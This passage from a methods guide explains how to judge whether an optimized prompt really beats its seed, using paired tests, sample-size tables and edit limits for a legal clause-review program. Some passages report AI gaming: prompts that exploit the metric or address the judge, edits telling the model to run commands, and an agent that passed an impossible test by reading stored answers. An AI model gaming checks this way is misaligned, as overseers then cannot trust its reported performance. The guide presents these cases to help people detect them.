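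## Deciding whether to accept an optimized prompt

Many questions about the research agent remain open because the checks covered only 12 to 48 items. A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding before the search how it will judge the result. The table lists the steps in order, with costs for the legal department's program and its 100 test clauses.

| Step | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
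| 1. Freeze a test set, split by supplier | Overfitting and copied answers | Errors in the metric or the labels | 100 labelled clauses that the search can't use |
| 2. Repeat the search with three random seeds | Gains that depend on one lucky run | Faults common to all runs | Three times the search budget |
| 3. Score the seed prompt and a careful hand-written prompt | Searches that add nothing to ordinary good writing | Whether a small lead is luck | 100 rollouts per prompt and an hour or two of writing |
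| 4. Run a paired test | Leads small enough to be luck | Metric exploitation | Nothing beyond the scores from step 3 |
| 5. Regrade a sample with a second metric or a person | Metric exploitation | Errors that both graders make | A few hours of a lawyer's time |
| 6. Read the prompt | Copied examples, narrow rules, phrases aimed at the judge | Missing rules and effects that the text doesn't state | Under an hour |
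| 7. List the items that got worse | Serious failures behind a better average | Cases too rare to be in the test set | Reading perhaps 5 to 20 clauses |

### Before opening the test set

The department should keep all of a supplier's contracts in the same set, as Lumer and colleagues did with news topics. It should also write down the metric and the smallest gain that would justify a change. If someone reads the test failures and then edits the prompt, the test set has become a validation set, and the next decision needs a test set of new clauses.

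Related clauses also provide less evidence than independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Repeating a search can be inexpensive. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* used three random seeds for every combination of optimizer and task. Its 54 searches, each using at most 500 task-model calls, and all its evaluations cost $88 in total. The department should pick one of its three prompts by validation score before opening the test set, because picking the best of the three by test score would bring back the winner's curse.

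Scoring the seed prompt twice also helps. In the same study, rerunning the seed prompt produced new violations of a given requirement on at most 0.7% of items, so larger changes under a new prompt were unlikely to be random variation in the output. DSPy's LabeledFewShot provides another baseline by adding labelled examples to the prompt without any search. If that works well enough, there is little reason to run a search.

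### How many test items

Both prompts should answer the same test items. Each item then contributes +1 if only the new prompt is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 if they agree. If the prompts disagree on a share $d$ of items and the new one is better by $\delta$, the variance of these values is $d - \delta^2$. Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

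For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose the prompts disagree on 20% of clauses and the new one is 5 points better, which means that it fixes 12.5% of clauses and breaks 7.5%. The department then needs

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.20 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 620$$

test clauses. The number depends heavily on both inputs:

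| True gain | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

With 100 test clauses and 20% disagreement, the department can reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more. Using 200 of its 300 clauses for the test would lower this threshold to about 9 points but leave only 100 for the search. These figures assume that the clauses are independent. If clustering by supplier makes the standard error 1.5 times as large, the number of test clauses needed rises from 620 to about 1,400.

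Running each prompt several times per clause can partly make up for a small test set. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But the example assumes that answers to the same question vary quite a lot. Even unlimited sampling would only reduce the difference to 6.6 points, because the result still depends on which questions are in the test set.

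Users of standard sample-size calculators can easily end up with about half the number of test items they need. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of comparing 65% with 60% accuracy, which requires 1,028 items. Three common tools give the size of one group in an unpaired comparison, and a user who multiplies this by the usual correction for pairing gets 515.

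### The paired test

McNemar's test ignores the items on which the prompts agree. If the prompts are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. Suppose the new prompt fixes 14 of the department's test clauses and breaks 6, for a gain of 8 points. Twenty fair coin tosses split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so the gain is not significant at the 5% level. A split of 15 to 5 would be significant, since a split at least that uneven occurs about 4% of the time.

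If a measured gain only just reaches significance and equals the true gain, a repeat of the test on new items has only about a 50% chance of being significant again. In Kotawala's terms, such a test has about half the items needed for 80% power.

A non-significant result does not show that two prompts are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods on 200 questions, with 18 disagreements favoring one and 17 the other. The paper calculates that this comparison could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more. Reporting this figure next to the result prevents readers from concluding that the methods are equal.

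The department can sometimes accept a prompt whose gain isn't statistically significant. A gain of 8 points is still the best estimate of the improvement. If the new prompt costs no more to run, passes the other checks and is easy to withdraw, adopting it may be a reasonable bet. A prompt that doubles the running cost or breaks important clauses needs stronger evidence.

### What 20 items can establish

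If the new prompt and the seed prompt get different results on 20% of items, they will differ on about four items in a 20-item test. Even if the new prompt wins all four, two equally good prompts would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. The smallest gain that is significant at the 5% level is six wins and no losses, or 30 points. A prompt that is truly 5 points better would score below the seed prompt in about 22% of such tests and tie with it in another 18%.

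A single score on 20 items is just as imprecise. If the program gets 17 right, the 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 64% to 95%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval still extends down to 84%, whereas the usual standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. In its simulations, nominal 95% intervals based on the usual standard error contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items.

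Twenty items can still reveal a disaster. If a new prompt breaks the output format on every item, three would be enough.

### Checking what the score leaves out

For step 5, the lawyer should grade outputs from both prompts without knowing which prompt produced each one. Grading only the new prompt's outputs measures their quality but not the improvement over the old prompt. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this narrower kind, for a program that extracts drug measurements from papers. Experts checked samples of the extracted records that existing databases lacked, and judged 92 of 100 correct for one class of drugs and 33 of 40 for another. The 95% Wilson interval for the smaller sample runs from 68% to 91%.

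A script can do part of the reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the reviewing model checks for runs of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for names or numbers that occur in only one case. Neither check shows whether a specific rule is legitimate. A rule passes Wahi's test if it would still be right after the team replaced every example. A 12-month limit on contract terms passes if company policy sets it but fails if the optimizer inferred it from three failed examples, so the reader needs to know where the rule came from.

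Reading the prompt doesn't show whether the model follows it. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, the optimized prompt still contained the key phrase of a requirement in 61 of 63 cases, but violations increased in 27 of those 61. If the reader finds copied examples, the department can also score a version without them, as Lumer and colleagues did, preferably on the whole test set.

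Step 7 matters because averages hide failures, such as the 59 test examples that newly failed in the earlier study of 17 edited prompts. The department should group the failures by cause before counting them. In the study of unscored requirements, 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations came from responses that were apparently cut off at the length limit, not from bad citations.

A rule that nothing may get worse is too strict. The study tested a rule that accepted a prompt only if violations did not increase on balance for any requirement. On the multi-step questions, this rule rejected all 21 optimized candidates and lost the entire gain in accuracy. In three runs, even the seed prompt failed the rule when scored again, because its results on one or two items had changed by chance. It is more sensible to forbid specific serious failures, such as missing an indemnity clause, and to weigh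 the others against the gains.

### Limits during the search

Some checks can stop a bad edit before any rollouts are run. In Wahi's system, a script rejects edits that change more than two instructions (five when the prompt needs restructuring) or add more than one example. It also rejects text that tells the model to open files or run commands. The script then applies the edit provisionally and confirms that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format. These checks take almost no compute. In one round on 100 cases, diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million.

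*SkillOpt* (2026) also limits edits, on the grounds that unlimited rewrites can erase useful rules or overfit to one failure. Its optimizer ranks the proposed edits and applies only the top few, and by default the limit shrinks over the run. This doesn't reliably prevent overfitting, since two of the SkillOpt prompts described earlier lost 3 and 6 points on HotpotQA. An edit limit slows the prompt's growth, but a long search can still add many narrow rules one at a time. A length limit caps the prompt's total length, though a fixed limit may exclude a useful rule. TextReg controls both length and scope, which worked better than a simple length penalty.

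The search should also parse actual outputs, but the team should first confirm that the seed prompt passes. In one experiment in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, any output that violated a requirement scored zero. Over 90% of the seed prompt's outputs violated the strict format rule, mostly because they had a code fence around the answer. MIPROv2 then returned the seed prompt in all six runs on the question-answering tasks. On the multi-step questions, GEPA and TextGrad produced far more valid output, but their accuracy was 6 and 14 points lower, respectively, than in their runs without the rule.

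A stricter standard for accepting edits can filter out some that scored better only by chance. *HERO* (2026) compares each candidate with the current prompt on the same examples, averages the improvement by source database so that no large source dominates, and requires an improvement of more than one point. That threshold is low for its first comparison, which uses 50 examples. If the two prompts' results differed on 20% of them, the standard error of the improvement would be about 6 points.

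*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a paired test, which compares the number of items an edit fixes (wins) with the number it breaks (losses). When wins and losses have equal weight, eight wins and no losses justify accepting an edit, but five wins and three losses don't. Users can also give losses more weight. If a loss counts twice as much as a win, wins must make up more than two-thirds of the items that changed. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, final scores averaged 8.7 points higher than when the same optimizer accepted any edit that raised the mean score. Comparing wins and losses item by item accounted for 6.2 of those points, and adding the significance test accounted for the other 2.5. The test's error rate applies to a single comparison, but the search makes many on the same validation set, so the final prompt still needs to be tested on unseen examples.

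Early stopping limits the number of candidates and the cost of the search. Wahi's loop stops after three rounds without a better training score. Some DSPy optimizers can stop when a candidate reaches a target score, which saves money but may end the search on a score reached by luck. *promptolution* (2025), a software library for prompt optimization, can stop at a token budget and write every prompt and its score to a file. The department can also use that file to see how many candidates the chosen prompt was compared with.

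### What the checks caught in practice

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds of optimization across ten test suites:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a deliberately impossible case | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate had already passed the automatic checks and a review by a language model. One of them reduced a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the examples revealed these drops, which is good evidence that edits need to be tested even after they have been reviewed.

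The other entries are harder to interpret. Wahi describes all 13 as corrupted or regressed changes, but the two rejections for too many examples may have happened because one file allowed three new examples and another allowed only one. The impossible case revealed that an agent was reading stored answers, not that it had made a bad edit. Wahi didn't run the same searches without the checks, so we can't tell from these counts how much any check improved the final prompts.

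Only the 100-case suite had a usable holdout. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points in training (nine cases out of 81) and 10.5 points on held-out cases (two out of 19). Wahi considers it unlikely that the similarity is a coincidence. The result is encouraging, but two held-out cases are too few to establish that the gain generalized. If the new prompt fixed two and broke none, the same result would occur one time in four if each change were equally likely to help or hurt. The run also doesn't show whether the checks are useful, because they rejected nothing.

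### With only 20 to 50 examples

Suppose the department has only 30 labelled clauses. If it split them into three sets of ten, each set would be too small for its purpose, so the department has to make a trade-off.

The option that needs the fewest rollouts is to skip the search and have someone who knows the contracts try to write a better prompt. The department then scores that prompt and the seed prompt on all 30 clauses, which takes 60 rollouts. If the writer did not use those clauses when writing the prompt, the comparison is free of selection bias, though it can confirm only a large gain.

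Simple edits come next, such as adding one missing rule or a few labelled clauses as demonstrations. DSPy's LabeledFewShot adds demonstrations without any model calls. The department can still test on all 30 clauses if it leaves each clause out of the demonstrations when scoring that clause. The test takes another 30 rollouts, and the longer prompt makes every later call more expensive.

If the department does search, it can try fewer candidates. In the earlier example, where all the prompts have 70% accuracy, picking the best of ten using 30 clauses would inflate the winner's score by 13 points, but picking the best of three would inflate it by only 7. Scoring three prompts also takes 90 rollouts instead of 300. However, trying fewer prompts lowers the chance of finding a much better one.

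Cross-validation uses the examples more fully but takes the most computation. In five-fold cross-validation, the department runs the search five times, each time on 24 clauses, and scores the resulting prompt on the other six, so each clause is used for testing once. The average score evaluates the search procedure rather than any one prompt, and a final prompt based on all 30 clauses requires a sixth search.

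Rao and colleagues used this approach with seven annotated papers, testing on each paper in turn after tuning on the other six. The F1 score was 0.63 with the seed prompt, 0.91 with GEPA and 0.98 with their own optimizer, which restricts how it can revise the prompt. They then kept the prompt with the best held-out score, which could favor a prompt whose held-out paper happened to be easy. As a stronger check, they tested the prompt on 15 unused papers about a related class of drugs, changing only the name of the drug class, and it scored at least 0.93. The seven papers contained 98 records, so there was more data for tuning than the number of papers suggests.

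Cross-validation can't make up for having very few examples. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) used it to choose among about 12 prompts with five examples. For most models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. It had about a 27% chance of being roughly 13 points worse. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the exact figures are out of date, but five examples remain a weak basis for choosing among a dozen prompts.

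The department could also label more clauses. At three minutes each, a test set of 620 would take a lawyer 31 hours, which may cost far more than the search. If the expected gain is small, it is probably better to improve the prompt by hand and collect labels as the program is used. A search on 30 clauses makes more sense when the seed prompt has an obvious fault, because fixing that could improve results enough to show up in a small test.
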